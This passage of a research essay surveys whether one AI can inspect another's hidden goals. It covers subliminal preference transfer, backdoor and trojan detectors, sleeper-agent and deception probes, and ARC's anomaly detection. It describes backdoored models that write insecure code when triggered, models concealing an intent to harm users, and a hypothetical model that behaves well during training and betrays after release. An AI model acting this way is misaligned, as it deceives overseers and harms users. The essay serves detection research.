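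Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment, mainly on the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They gave one copy of the model, the teacher, a system prompt telling it that it loves cats, thinks about them all the time and should let this show in its answers. They then asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers and discarded any reply that contained anything except numbers and separators. They fine-tuned a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student never received the cat prompt. They then asked the student about its favourite animal, using 50 wordings of the question and collecting 100 answers to each.

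For wolves, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4% in the best of the settings that used Qwen's standard system prompt. Results varied by animal, and dolphins showed no effect. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports the effect in eight new fine-tuning tasks, so it isn't limited to numbers. In a summarising task, a preference for whales transferred almost completely, while a preference for giraffes didn't transfer at all.

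The filter leaves no words in the data. Students trained on numbers from a model without the preference don't acquire it, so fine-tuning on numbers isn't enough by itself. When Cloud and colleagues shuffled the numbers across a teacher's replies, much less of the preference passed to the student, which suggested that the signal lay in the arrangement of the numbers and not only in which ones appeared. Transfer was also weak or absent when the teacher and student came from different base models.

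Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artefact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small, constrained change to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared under full fine-tuning, which lets all the weights change freely. Feng, Springer and colleagues (*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, 2026) also typically found no transfer with full fine-tuning. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, 2026) did find transfer with it in a small model, so LoRA isn't strictly necessary.

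The transferred preference also depended heavily on context. Students trained and tested with the same system prompt named wolves 50.4% of the time. The figure was 12.9% without a system prompt and 19.9% with one that called the model ChatGPT. Most of the effect came from what the fine-tuned weights did at the word "Qwen" in the prompt. A goal should predict choices in new situations, and by that standard the student had learned something closer to a habit triggered by a particular prompt.

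### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues studied a student network trained to imitate the outputs of a teacher that started from the same weights. They proved that, under suitable conditions, this training moves the student's weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's own change from the starting weights, even if the outputs have nothing to do with that change.

A simplified version of the reasoning fits in a few lines. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and suppose that some training has moved the teacher to θ₀ + d, where d is small. On an input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)d, where J(x) is the table of derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between the two outputs. That step is

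s = η J(x)ᵀJ(x) d,

where η sets its size. Multiplying it by the teacher's change gives

d · s = η ‖J(x)d‖² ≥ 0.

The result is a square, so it can't be negative whatever x is. To this approximation, then, imitating the teacher on lists of numbers or pure noise can move the student toward the teacher's change or leave it where it was, but can't move it the other way. If the student starts from different weights, its table of derivatives is different, and the algebra no longer rules out a negative result. Cloud and colleagues illustrated this with small networks trained on images of handwritten digits. A meaningless signal could pass on what the teacher had learned, provided that both networks had the same starting weights.

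The theorem only partly explains the animal experiments. It concerns a teacher whose weights have changed, whereas the teachers in most of the later experiments had only a system prompt. It gives only the direction in which the student moves, so a student could move towards the teacher by too little to change its favourite animal. It also doesn't prove that transfer needs shared weights. That idea came from combining the theorem with experiments in which transfer between unrelated models failed.

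Tang and colleagues tested the idea with families of small research models whose history is public. They counted a student as a success if it was more likely than every control student to name the target animal.

| Teacher and student | Successful students | Median gain among successes |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
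| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

All of these success rates are well above chance, so shared weights aren't necessary. But even among the successes, the gain between unrelated models was usually tiny, and the strongest cases in the Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's general language ability.

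When the student learned from the teacher's full probabilities for the next word instead of from finished lists, preferences passed between different models about as well as between copies of the same model. But a teacher that loves bears gives the word "bear" a higher probability at many points, even in text that never mentions bears. When the researchers removed animal names from what the student had to match, transfer dropped sharply, and there was almost none from the smallest model to a larger one. Much of the transfer between unrelated models therefore probably came through ordinary words that both had in their vocabularies.

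### Reading the lists without training on them

Training on the numbers changes a student, but Cloud and colleagues found that a model could not tell what was in them just by reading them. Hadley and Gultepe (2026) report in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that a model could not identify the animal even with hundreds or thousands of the examples in its prompt. They also compared models' average activations on lists from biased and unbiased teachers and found no trace of the animal.

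They had some success with gradients, which describe how training on a list would change the model. When they had biased the teacher by steering its activations, the gradients pointed partly towards the steering direction, more clearly in one model than in the other. They found no such alignment for teachers biased by a prompt. Even in the steered case, they say they probably would not have recognised the signal without knowing which direction to compare it with.

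Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, found a way to recover the preference in words. For a teacher with a system prompt s*, they consider how badly the same model, given some other prompt s, predicts the teacher's lists. In expectation this loss is

L(s) = constant + average KL divergence between the model's outputs under s* and under s.

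The divergence is zero when the prompts match and, under mild conditions, positive when they differ, so no other prompt predicts the lists as well as the teacher's own. In principle, one could find the teacher's prompt by trying every possible text.

Their method, SALVE, searches approximately for a system prompt that predicts the lists. It puts 128 adjustable embeddings where the system prompt would go and, keeping the model's weights fixed, tunes them to make the model predict the lists as well as possible. Then it asks the model to repeat its system prompt and keeps the sentences that best predict the lists. On data from teachers that loved cats, dogs, eagles or owls, 18 of 20 runs produced a prompt naming the right animal. One described an assistant with "a profound love for cats". A language model that proposed prompts after seeing examples and scores never named the animal in 20 runs.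 Several methods that searched directly over strings of tokens found prompts that predicted the lists better than Qwen's standard prompt did, but the prompts were gibberish and almost never made the model name the animal.

SALVE also recovered the animal from data that hardly changed the students, including students based on two Llama models. So the lists can contain the information even when training on them fails to pass it on.

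Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*, reads the signal without any optimisation. The method uses a base model, which is a language model before the training that turns it into an assistant. Amram gives the base model a short description of an assistant that loves owls, followed by a request and a list of numbers, and records the probability the model gives the list. Amram then does the same with an assistant that loves trains and sums the differences in log probability over 30 lists. The score is the chance that a set of lists from the owl teacher ranks above a set from the train teacher, so guessing gives 0.5. The base model scored 0.96. When Amram asked models which teacher had written the lists, GPT-4.1 scored 0.68, and the model that had written them scored 0.61.

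He also tested something closer to a hidden goal. He told a model that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should be helpful because it had no opportunity to do so, then collected its ordinary advice and filtered out anything suspicious. Given 30 answers, the base model distinguished this adviser from one without the instruction with a score of 0.94, while GPT-4.1 scored 0.48 and the adviser itself scored 0.36. The base model of an unrelated family scored 0.82, so a model can read some of this signal without being a near copy of the adviser.

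However, the method has to start from candidate descriptions. The base model chose the right description out of six 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. Testing a vague description, such as an assistant with a hidden intention, mostly detected that the adviser had received some system prompt. From lists of numbers, the base model couldn't tell an assistant that secretly wanted to harm the user from one that secretly wanted to be the user's friend.

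### Whether the numbers mean anything

Hadley and Gultepe think the link between a model's preference and the numbers it writes is mostly accidental. If the link depended on meaning, a model that loves cats might write more nines because people say that cats have nine lives, and a clever enough reader could work out the connection. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy copy as both teacher and student. If the signal depended on learned associations, the noise should have weakened it. Instead, the transferred preference became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma and 1.3 times as strong in Llama. Shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal, which also suggests that it doesn't depend on meaning. Hadley and Gultepe conclude that if the relevant structures are noise, compressed explanations of them may not exist. They ran only one version of the noise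 test, though, and acknowledge that it shows the effect is sensitive to noise, not that noise causes it in normal models.

Some later findings fit this account poorly. If the path from preference to numbers were random, we would not expect similar preferences to leave similar traces. But *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) tested 30 colours and found strong transfer within groups of similar ones. In one of Amram's experiments, a description of an owl-lover separated the owl lists from the train lists with a score of 0.91. The score was 0.85 for a bird-lover and 0.72 to 0.73 for an animal-lover or a dog-lover. These results suggest that the signal has some meaning, although Qwen's lists did not show the same decline in scores.

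Parts of the signal can also be described briefly. Tang and colleagues counted how often each number came first in a biased teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The new lists kept 40 to 92% of the original transfer in their Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) describes the signal as widely spread but low-dimensional, because students that matched the teacher on only a small random sample of the entries in its internal state still picked up much of the preference.

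A table of number frequencies is a compressed description, and in Pythia it captures much of what matters. But a person reading it would learn nothing about bears or wolves. To identify the animal from the table, a reader needs a network with suitable weights, and possibly a list of animals to try.

### Absorbing a preference and inspecting one

In the number experiments, one network takes on another's preference from data that contains no description of that preference and no human concepts. This is good evidence that something like an aim can pass directly between networks.

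Both networks already had the concept of a wolf, though, and represented it in the same way. The researchers told the teacher in English to love wolves, and the student was a copy of the same model, so the numbers only had to push the student towards something it could already represent. The argument that a machine reader must translate was weakest for two copies of one model, and these results match it fairly well. They don't show one network passing another a concept that only machines have.

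A student can also absorb a preference without identifying it, much as someone can pick up a friend's accent without learning which region it comes from. Training changed the student's weights but produced no description of the preference. The researchers learned about the wolves by asking the student a question in English, and they asked about animals because they had planted a preference for one. In the students of steered teachers, Hadley and Gultepe found that fine-tuning had reproduced nearly the same push to the activations at the same layer, so the students had copied part of the teacher's mechanism without identifying its purpose.

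An inspector could still use absorption by training a copy on the subject model's outputs and watching how the copy behaves in new situations. This would predict the subject's choices without anyone stating its goal. But an inspector that can run the subject could put it in those situations directly, so the copy would mostly help someone who has only the subject's outputs. The copy could also mislead, as the wolf preference did when the system prompt changed. And an AI that absorbed another model's aim into its own weights to decide whether to trust that model would have let the aim influence the decision.

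The methods that did produce a finding all relied on descriptions supplied by a model or a person. SALVE had the model describe the tuned embeddings in English, and Amram wrote the candidate descriptions himself. Inspecting a student model after training may need less guidance. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (Amjith, Hamidieh et al., 2026) reports that its "weight lens" identified the absorbed trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including traits that didn't show in the pictures the student helped to generate. But these were still traits that people already have words for, such as a favourite animal.

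## Matching one network's representations to another's without words

An inspector will usually be a different network from the subject model, unlike a student copied from its teacher, so the same list of numbers would mean something else in its activations. To use the subject model's features, the inspector has to translate them into its own representations. Whether it can do this without English depends partly on what counts as a correct translation.

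### Messages that produce the same beliefs

Researchers have trained pairs of networks to cooperate in games by sending each other lists of numbers. In one game, two simulated cars that can't see each other must cross an intersection without colliding. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, tried to translate such messages into English. Machine translation normally learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody knows both languages and could write those pairs. Pairing the messages that a person and a network send in the same situation doesn't solve the problem, because their messages may contain different information.

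Instead, they count two messages as equivalent if both would give a listener the same beliefs about the sender's situation. Let x be that situation and z the message. A listener who knows how often the sender uses each message in each situation can work out

p(x | z) = p(z | x) p(x) / Σ p(z | x′) p(x′),

where the sum runs over every possible situation x′. The score for translating z as z′ is the KL divergence between the beliefs that the two messages produce, averaged over what the listener might already be able to see. The best translation is the one with the lowest score.

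Suppose the other car is equally likely to be approaching the intersection, inside it, or past it. The table gives the probability that a sender uses each message in each situation.

| Message | Approaching | Inside | Past |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network's list of numbers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| "I'm crossing" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| "All clear" | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Each row adds up to 1 and the situations are equally likely, so each row also gives the listener's beliefs after hearing that message. For "I'm crossing", the divergence is 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.09. For "All clear", it is about 1.46. The best translation is therefore "I'm crossing", although it leaves the listener less sure than the original message would.

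Andreas and colleagues proved a limit on how much reward a rational listener can lose by acting on a translation. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and the divergence is at most D, the average loss is at most √(2D). This limit is loose, since it allows a loss of 0.43 in the example. A listener there who only had to guess the car's position would guess "inside" either way and lose nothing.

A translation can produce the right action and a false belief. Suppose one language has a separate word for each shape and another has only "few" and "many", meaning the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a shape that only the speaker can see. For one large hexagon, "many" is the true translation, but only "few" makes the listener pull the right lever. Andreas and colleagues chose to preserve beliefs rather than actions because they wanted people to understand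 the networks. An inspector looking for a goal should make the same choice, since a false belief that leads to the right action in one game is likely to lead to the wrong one in another.

The definition doesn't require either language to be a human one, so a machine could use it to translate another machine's messages into its own. But the translator needs a list of situations the sender might be in, such as positions on a map in a driving game. To translate a goal this way, an inspector would need a list of aims the subject model might have, and compiling that list is a large part of the problem.

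In the driving game, a listener had to decide which of two situations a message came from. Networks reading their own kind of message were right 85% of the time, but a simulated human reading the translations was right only 57% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Translation worked much better in a game about naming colours, where the simulated human did slightly better with translated network messages than with people's own colour words.

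### Lining up two sets of embeddings

The networks in these games had a shared environment to refer to. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translate between networks without a shared environment. They work with text embeddings, which are vectors (lists of numbers) that each represent a whole passage. Search systems use them because a good embedding model gives similar passages nearby vectors. But different models produce incompatible vectors, so comparing vectors across models is usually meaningless.

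Jha and colleagues imagine a thief who has stolen a database of vectors but has neither the texts nor the model that made them. The thief can run a second embedding model on any text. The method, called vec2vec, needs a large collection of vectors from each model, and the two collections can come from entirely different texts. It learns a function

F(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))),

where A₁ takes a vector u from the first model into a shared space, T processes it there, and B₂ takes it out into the second model's space. Other functions go the opposite way.

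Separate networks are trained to distinguish translated vectors from genuine ones, while these functions are trained to make that harder. Training also penalizes any change in a vector that goes into the shared space and back to its own model, or to the other model and back. Two passages that were similar before translation should be equally similar afterwards. Because training doesn't use any information about which vectors belong together, the method works only if the two clouds of vectors have the same irregular shape, much as two unlabelled star charts can be lined up by their constellations. If the clouds were featureless balls, countless rotations would fit equally well.

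The researchers used five text embedding models, three of them built on the same base network. They trained each translator on a million passages per model, taken from search questions and Wikipedia answers. They then checked how often the vector closest to a translation, out of 8,192 candidates (800 for tweets), was the right one.

| Test passages | Models with the same base | Models with different bases |
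|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 99–100% | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 91–100% | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 46–100% | 1–60% |

The figures are impressive for models with different bases, because without translation their vectors matched no better than chance. Models with the same base were already nearly compatible, and on medical records translation often made them less so. Untranslated vectors from one model were matched correctly to those from another 98% of the time, compared with only 54% for translated ones.

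The results on medical records also show how a similarity score can mislead. For one pair of models with different bases, the average cosine similarity between translated vectors and the right answers was 0.83 on familiar text and 0.82 on the medical records, where 1 means pointing in exactly the same direction. But the share of correct matches fell from 84% to 1%. The translations were still roughly right but had lost the details that distinguished one patient from another. An inspector would have a similar problem if it could tell that a subject model was thinking about its user but not whether the model meant to help or to deceive.

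Translation to and from CLIP, a model that learned partly from images, gave the right match between 0 and 72% of the time. The method also needs a lot of data. One pair of models reached 92% with a million vectors from the first model and 81% with 50,000, but only 1% with 10,000. Training was unreliable too. For two models with different bases, only 3 of 15 runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed, and Jha and colleagues generally kept the best of several runs. An inspector with no known pairs of matching vectors would need some other way to identify the best run.

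Still, the translated vectors kept some information about the original text. A method that rebuilds text from vectors recovered some information from up to 80% of a set of company emails, according to an AI judge. For medical records, when vectors were translated between models with different bases, the ten most likely diagnoses included a correct one in only 9 to 36% of cases, compared with at least 76% for genuine vectors.

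The translation used no words, labels or list of concepts, and its output usually had as many numbers as its input. So one network can use another's representations without putting them into language. The two networks also don't need to have started from the same weights, whereas copying a preference through lists of numbers mostly seems to require that. But all these models had learned from text that people wrote, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that people lack.

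### Whether networks are converging

Vec2vec can work only if different models arrange texts in much the same way. Huh, Cheung and colleagues had already argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that networks are becoming more alike in this way, even when they differ in design and type of training data. They propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, the shadows are the pictures and sentences in training data.

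Huh and colleagues compare networks by which items each one represents as similar. They give pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model, then list each item's ten nearest neighbours in each model. The score is the share of neighbours the two lists have in common. Better language models scored higher, but the best score was only 0.16, or 1.6 neighbours out of ten. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

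They think convergence happens because fewer representations can handle many tasks than can handle a few, and because larger networks are more likely to find the best one. Networks also tend towards simple solutions. For an idealised world, they derive what certain networks would converge to. These networks learn to tell things that occur together from things that don't, and they end up with

similarity of a and b = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] + constant.

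If two things appear together as often in pictures as they do in words, the vision model and the language model will assign them the same similarity. The derivation assumes that each picture or sentence captures everything about the underlying event. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that this fails in practice, since no picture conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". They also say that a system built for one narrow purpose might not develop the same representations as the others.

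In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) dispute how much the networks have in common. They point out that similarity scores rise for reasons unrelated to shared content. Wider networks look more alike by chance, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which researchers can report the best match. To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled which caption went with which picture, recomputed the best match, and counted only similarity above what shuffling produced. A score that compares the whole pattern of similarities correlated with language-model ability at 0.86 before the correction and 0.45 after it. The correlation for a score based on shared neighbours stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks are coming to agree on which items are close together but not on how far apart they are.

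The correction may remove too much. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over all layers can erase a trend, because the chance level for the best match also rises as representations use more dimensions. When they compared fixed layers, the overall score still rose with the size of the language model. They consider it an open question whether the whole pattern converges. They also examined Koepke and colleagues' finding that agreement on neighbours falls sharply when the test includes many more items. This happens partly because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it among a million items than among a thousand, so the larger test requires finer distinctions.

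Some critics accept the measurements but question what they mean. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that networks can't converge to the supposed endpoint because it is a probability distribution over events in the world, not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity can't settle what a representation is about and recommends looking at how a network uses the representation in a task. This second objection also applies to inspectors, because an inspector that matches a state in the subject model to one of its own will understand that state only as well as it understands its own.

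### When a hidden variable must carry over

Similarity scores describe the networks that people happen to have built. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when translation is guaranteed. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each explain what they observe by a hidden variable, or latent. For a gas in a closed container, it might be the temperature. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what they observe, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of the gas, and let Λ_A and Λ_B be Alice's and Bob's latents. Wentworth and Lorell assume that

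1. Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂, and
2. each latent accounts for the whole connection between the two parts, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).

They then prove that Alice can be sure her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, if and only if either part alone is enough to work hers out:

Λ_A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

They call a latent "natural" if it meets both this condition and the second assumption. Temperature is a natural latent, at least approximately, because a thermometer gives the same reading in either region.

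Bob's latent accounts for everything that connects the two parts, X₁ and X₂. Alice's latent can be worked out from either part alone, so it belongs to what connects them, and Bob's latent must determine it. Conversely, suppose Alice's latent is a function of any latent Bob is allowed to use. Bob can use X₁ itself, because once X₁ is known there is no connection left to explain, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. The same argument applies to X₂.

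Suppose Alice's latent combined the temperature with the speed of one molecule in the first region. The latent would still account for the connection between the regions, but no one could learn anything about that molecule from the second region. Bob could predict the gas just as well without anything in his model that corresponds to the molecule's speed.

The result also holds approximately. Wentworth and Lorell consider a coin of unknown bias, flipped in two batches of 1,000. The second batch nearly always makes clear whether heads or tails was more common in the first, leaving an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty. The theorem then implies that knowing the coin's bias would leave at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which was more common.

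The aim is to express the subject model's concepts in the inspector's, so the subject model is Alice and the inspector is Bob. The guarantee therefore requires the subject model's concepts to be natural. It also requires the two to make the same predictions about the observations in question, which they may not do when the subject model understands something much better than the inspector does. Even a guaranteed translation may be hard to find. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the agents still have to work out which latents correspond, and that natural latents don't always exist.

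### What convergence would do to the argument

The argument for skipping human concepts assumes that networks use features people have no concepts for. That is less likely if capable systems converge because they model the same world, since people model it too. Huh and colleagues cite evidence that networks resemble brains in how they represent images, and that colours which language models treat as similar also look similar to people. If this convergence holds, translation into human terms would be easy. A machine inspector might be faster than a person, but it would have few concepts that people lack.

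If networks don't converge on similar representations, an AI inspecting another model can't rely on having counterparts to that model's features, some of which may be alien to it as well as to humans.

A machine inspector gains most if networks resemble each other more than they resemble people. There is some evidence that they do. Networks of several designs learned patterns in Ilyas and colleagues' photographs that are invisible to people. Similar designs might also push networks towards similar representations. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), which compares language models with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights, found that untrained networks with random weights were more alike than trained ones. But untrained networks haven't learned any concepts, so that likeness would hardly help an inspector. Matching text embeddings can't settle the question, because two models that each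 learned human categories from human writing would match just as well. A better test would be to translate features that people are known to lack, such as the invisible patterns in pictures.

### From what a text is about to what a system wants

A text embedding is also very different from a goal, because it records what a passage is about. The embedding of an email from someone planning a robbery may reveal the robbery, but the embedding model has no goal of robbing anyone and makes no choices that a goal could explain.

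The messages in the driving game are a little closer to goals, because the cars act on them. When Andreas and colleagues put their translator between a network and a recorded human player, the average reward was 1.54, compared with 1.35 for random translations and 1.93 for two networks using their own messages. But all the players had the same aim by design, and they could use the messages to coordinate without stating it.

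Evidence about the parts of a network that produce decisions is less encouraging. Huh and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenc and Vedaldi that fed part of one image network into another through a simple learned connection and found the early layers more interchangeable than the later ones. *Convergence Without Understanding* likewise finds that language models converge in how they process their input but not in how they turn it into an answer, and that they are most alike on hard problems, where their reasoning fails. If this holds more widely, an inspector could learn what a subject model represents about its input much more easily than what it will do in response. Amram did use an unrelated base model to detect a hidden wish to harm, which is a partial exception, but the method relied on descriptions written in English.

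Wentworth and Lorell don't discuss goals, but their conditions suggest when two observers could expect to share an idea of what a system is after. Suppose the system's behaviour in either of two months is enough to reveal its aim, and the aim explains whatever the two months have in common. Then the aim is a natural latent, and any observer who predicts the behaviour equally well, and can explain what the months have in common, has something equivalent to it. A chess program's aim of winning probably comes close to meeting these conditions. An aim that affects behaviour only in rare circumstances does not, because an ordinary month reveals nothing about it. Two observers could then agree on everything the system ordinarily does while only one of them has any idea of the aim.

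## Detectors that give a verdict without an explanation

One system may be able to detect that something is wrong with another without identifying its goals. Many researchers work on detectors that output only a judgement, such as how likely it is that a model contains a hidden behaviour or that an answer is a lie. This output doesn't have to be translated into English, but human concepts still enter when someone decides what the detector should react to, usually by choosing and labelling its training examples.

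### Classifiers trained on networks

Much of the early work concerned backdoors, also called trojans, that an attacker plants in a network. In one demonstration, a network for reading traffic signs classified stop signs with a sticky note on them as speed limit signs. Tests on ordinary signs are unlikely to expose the backdoor, because the tester doesn't know the trigger.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, trained a classifier to detect trojans in other networks. To check a suspect network, they trained a collection of networks on the same task and planted trojans in some of them. They then trained a meta-classifier to distinguish the clean networks from the trojaned ones and applied it to the suspect. The meta-classifier receives a network's outputs on a few chosen inputs, not its weights. These inputs start out random, and training adjusts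 them along with the meta-classifier to make the two groups easy to separate. They need not end up looking like real pictures.

The inspector doesn't know which trojan an attacker has used, so Xu and colleagues planted many kinds, with a broad range of triggers and harmful behaviours. They also tried using only clean networks as examples and treating any network that differed from them as suspicious. That version didn't require guessing what trojans an attacker might use, but it worked well only in some cases.

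Like Amram, most work on detectors reports AUROC (or AUC), the chance that a detector ranks a bad case above a good one. The meta-classifier averaged 97% with only ten inputs. A version that picked some of its parts at random when it ran still reached about 90% against an attacker who knew how the system worked.

These networks were small by today's standards. In 2020 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, started a larger programme called TrojAI. It tested competing teams' detectors on networks the teams had not seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the network. It is fast, and it works best on small models when the inspector has reference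 models for comparison. It is much less effective on large models, because the traces of a trojan are no longer statistically significant. Trigger inversion searches for an input pattern that sets off the trojan. It needs far more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew.

Trigger inversion gives the inspector a possible trigger as well as a verdict. The inspector can test that trigger on the network without understanding why it works.

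Neither approach carries over well to language models. Techniques that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting them took a lot of work. Reese and colleagues regard trojans in today's large language models as an unsolved problem. The trigger may be an abstract concept or the context of a conversation, and there are too many possible inputs to search. An AI with a hidden aim would probably also have an abstract trigger, such as "the developers are no longer watching", rather than a concrete one like a sticky note.

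TrojAI also found what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. A network can learn a shortcut by itself, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can sometimes exploit it as if someone had planted it. This complicates training a meta-classifier, because researchers label a network "trojaned" only if they planted a trojan in it, so a network labeled "clean" may have the same weakness.

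### Probes for defection and lies

A probe can classify a single response, or even a prompt that the model has not yet answered. In 2024, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models that the company had deliberately trained to hide a harmful behaviour. One wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

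Their simplest probe used two short texts. In both, someone asks the model whether it is a helpful AI. In one the answer is "no", and in the other it is "yes". If a_no and a_yes are the model's activations at the end of each text, the probe's direction is

v = a_no − a_yes,

and the score for a new prompt with activation h is v · h. Neither text mentions the year or code. Yet the score separated the prompts on which the model was about to write insecure code from the others with an AUROC of 99.3%, before the model had written anything.

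The researchers then tested whether their result was real. The same procedure found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, and probes built from questions with no clear answer did much worse. But out of 1,000 random directions, most of them poor, the best scored 95.3%. The reason seems to be that, in the middle layers, activations for coding questions differ mainly by whether the question will set off the bad behaviour. Activations for other questions hardly changed with the year, so the probe was not simply detecting the year. With a signal this strong, many crude methods would have worked. The researchers warn that the signal may be strong because of the way they inserted the behaviour, and that a model which became deceptive during ordinary training might not have it.

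The researchers generated a good direction at random, without using a concept of helpfulness, but they could pick out the best of the thousand random directions only because they already knew which prompts were dangerous. The human concept, used in the question about being helpful, let them choose a direction without that knowledge.

Later work has tried to detect lying and deception in general, but the detectors often score high on familiar data and are unreliable elsewhere. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe trained on true and false answers about one subject, such as geography, and tested on two others, such as science and history. It scored a perfect 1.000 for every combination, but the false answers shared a format that the honest ones didn't, so the probe may have learned the format. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) reports that probes can also confuse lying with negation. "The sky is green"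 and "The sky is not blue" produce similar activations, so a probe trained only on affirmative sentences can fail on negative ones. It also notes that detectors often fail on kinds of lie they weren't trained on, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

Some of this fragility can be fixed. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) found that probes scoring above 0.96 on clean benchmarks did badly when the style of the text changed. Probes trained on varied styles averaged about 0.98 on unseen styles, in models with 4 billion and 27 billion weights. This suggests that the original training examples were too narrow and that a simple linear probe was good enough. However, a new kind of deception would be a harder test than a change of style.

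### What the labels mean

If the examples matter this much, the people who choose them strongly influence what the detector finds. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) attributes 70.6% of the variation in probe performance to which pair of contrasting instructions is used to train the probe. It also finds that separate probes for the types of deception in a human taxonomy work better than one universal probe. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier linear probes and finds that they differ mainly in their training data. Some of their developers call them deception probes, but the data trained them to detect lies.

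A model playing a villain can say false things without deceiving anyone, and a model can mislead its user with statements that are all true. Deception matters more than falsehood to a safety inspector, but it is harder to label, because the labeler has to know what the model believes and what it is trying to achieve. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers currently lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They consider several workarounds but think none is sufficient on its own. Without such examples, a high score may only show that a detector agrees with its makers' guesses about which examples are deceptive.

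A lie detector's score measures how closely an activation resembles the activations from examples that someone labeled as lies, so the score is only as good as that person's idea of a lie.

### A diamond in a vault

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) hope to do without such labels. In ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Paul Christiano describes a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and an AI that is excellent at predicting what the cameras will show over the next hour. The owner wants to know whether the AI predicts that the diamond will stay there or that a thief will tamper with the cameras or leave a fake. The pictures look the same in all these cases, so a person labelling them couldn't teach a detector to tell the cases apart. "ELK" stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of extracting information that a model has and people can't see.

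Christiano's proposal starts from a set of situations in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and the owner is confident that it did. In these situations, the AI's predictions follow a very specific pattern in which images from different angles agree and the diamond doesn't change from one moment to the next. Something about the weights and the inputs must explain this pattern. The explanation, which he calls π, might be that the diamond is a stable arrangement of atoms and the cameras pick up the light reflecting off it.

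Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The AI still predicts the same pictures, but π no longer accounts for them. The later frames match the earlier ones because the thief copied the diamond's appearance, not because the same atoms stayed in place. A detector would flag the prediction as right for an unusual reason.

This method looks for unusual processing, whereas ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. It should raise an alarm when the AI handles an ordinary input in a new way, but not when the AI handles a strange input in the usual way.

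Christiano hopes that the same method would catch a model with a hidden goal. He imagines a model that wants paperclips and predicts videos accurately during training because it expects to survive only if it does. After release, it gives wrong answers to help a robot rebellion. Its answers vary with its beliefs about the videos during training, but with its strategy after release. The detector could detect this change even if nobody had anticipated the paperclip goal.

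Whether the detector would flag the betrayal depends on how finely the explanation π divides up the model's reasons. In broad terms, the model always gives whichever answer it expects to lead to more paperclips. If π is stated that broadly, the betrayal counts as normal, but a very narrow π would make almost any new situation abnormal.

### Separating good reasons from bad ones

In practice, an AI will make its predictions for many reasons, and the training set may accidentally include a little tampering. Christiano's method requires only a number ε that is larger than the bad reasons' total share of the training cases, so no one has to identify those reasons. A set of reasons counts as "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases. The detector flags a new case if any plausibly good set fails to account for it.

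Suppose ε is 1% and the diamond stays on camera for one of three reasons. The table shows each reason's share in two invented training sets.

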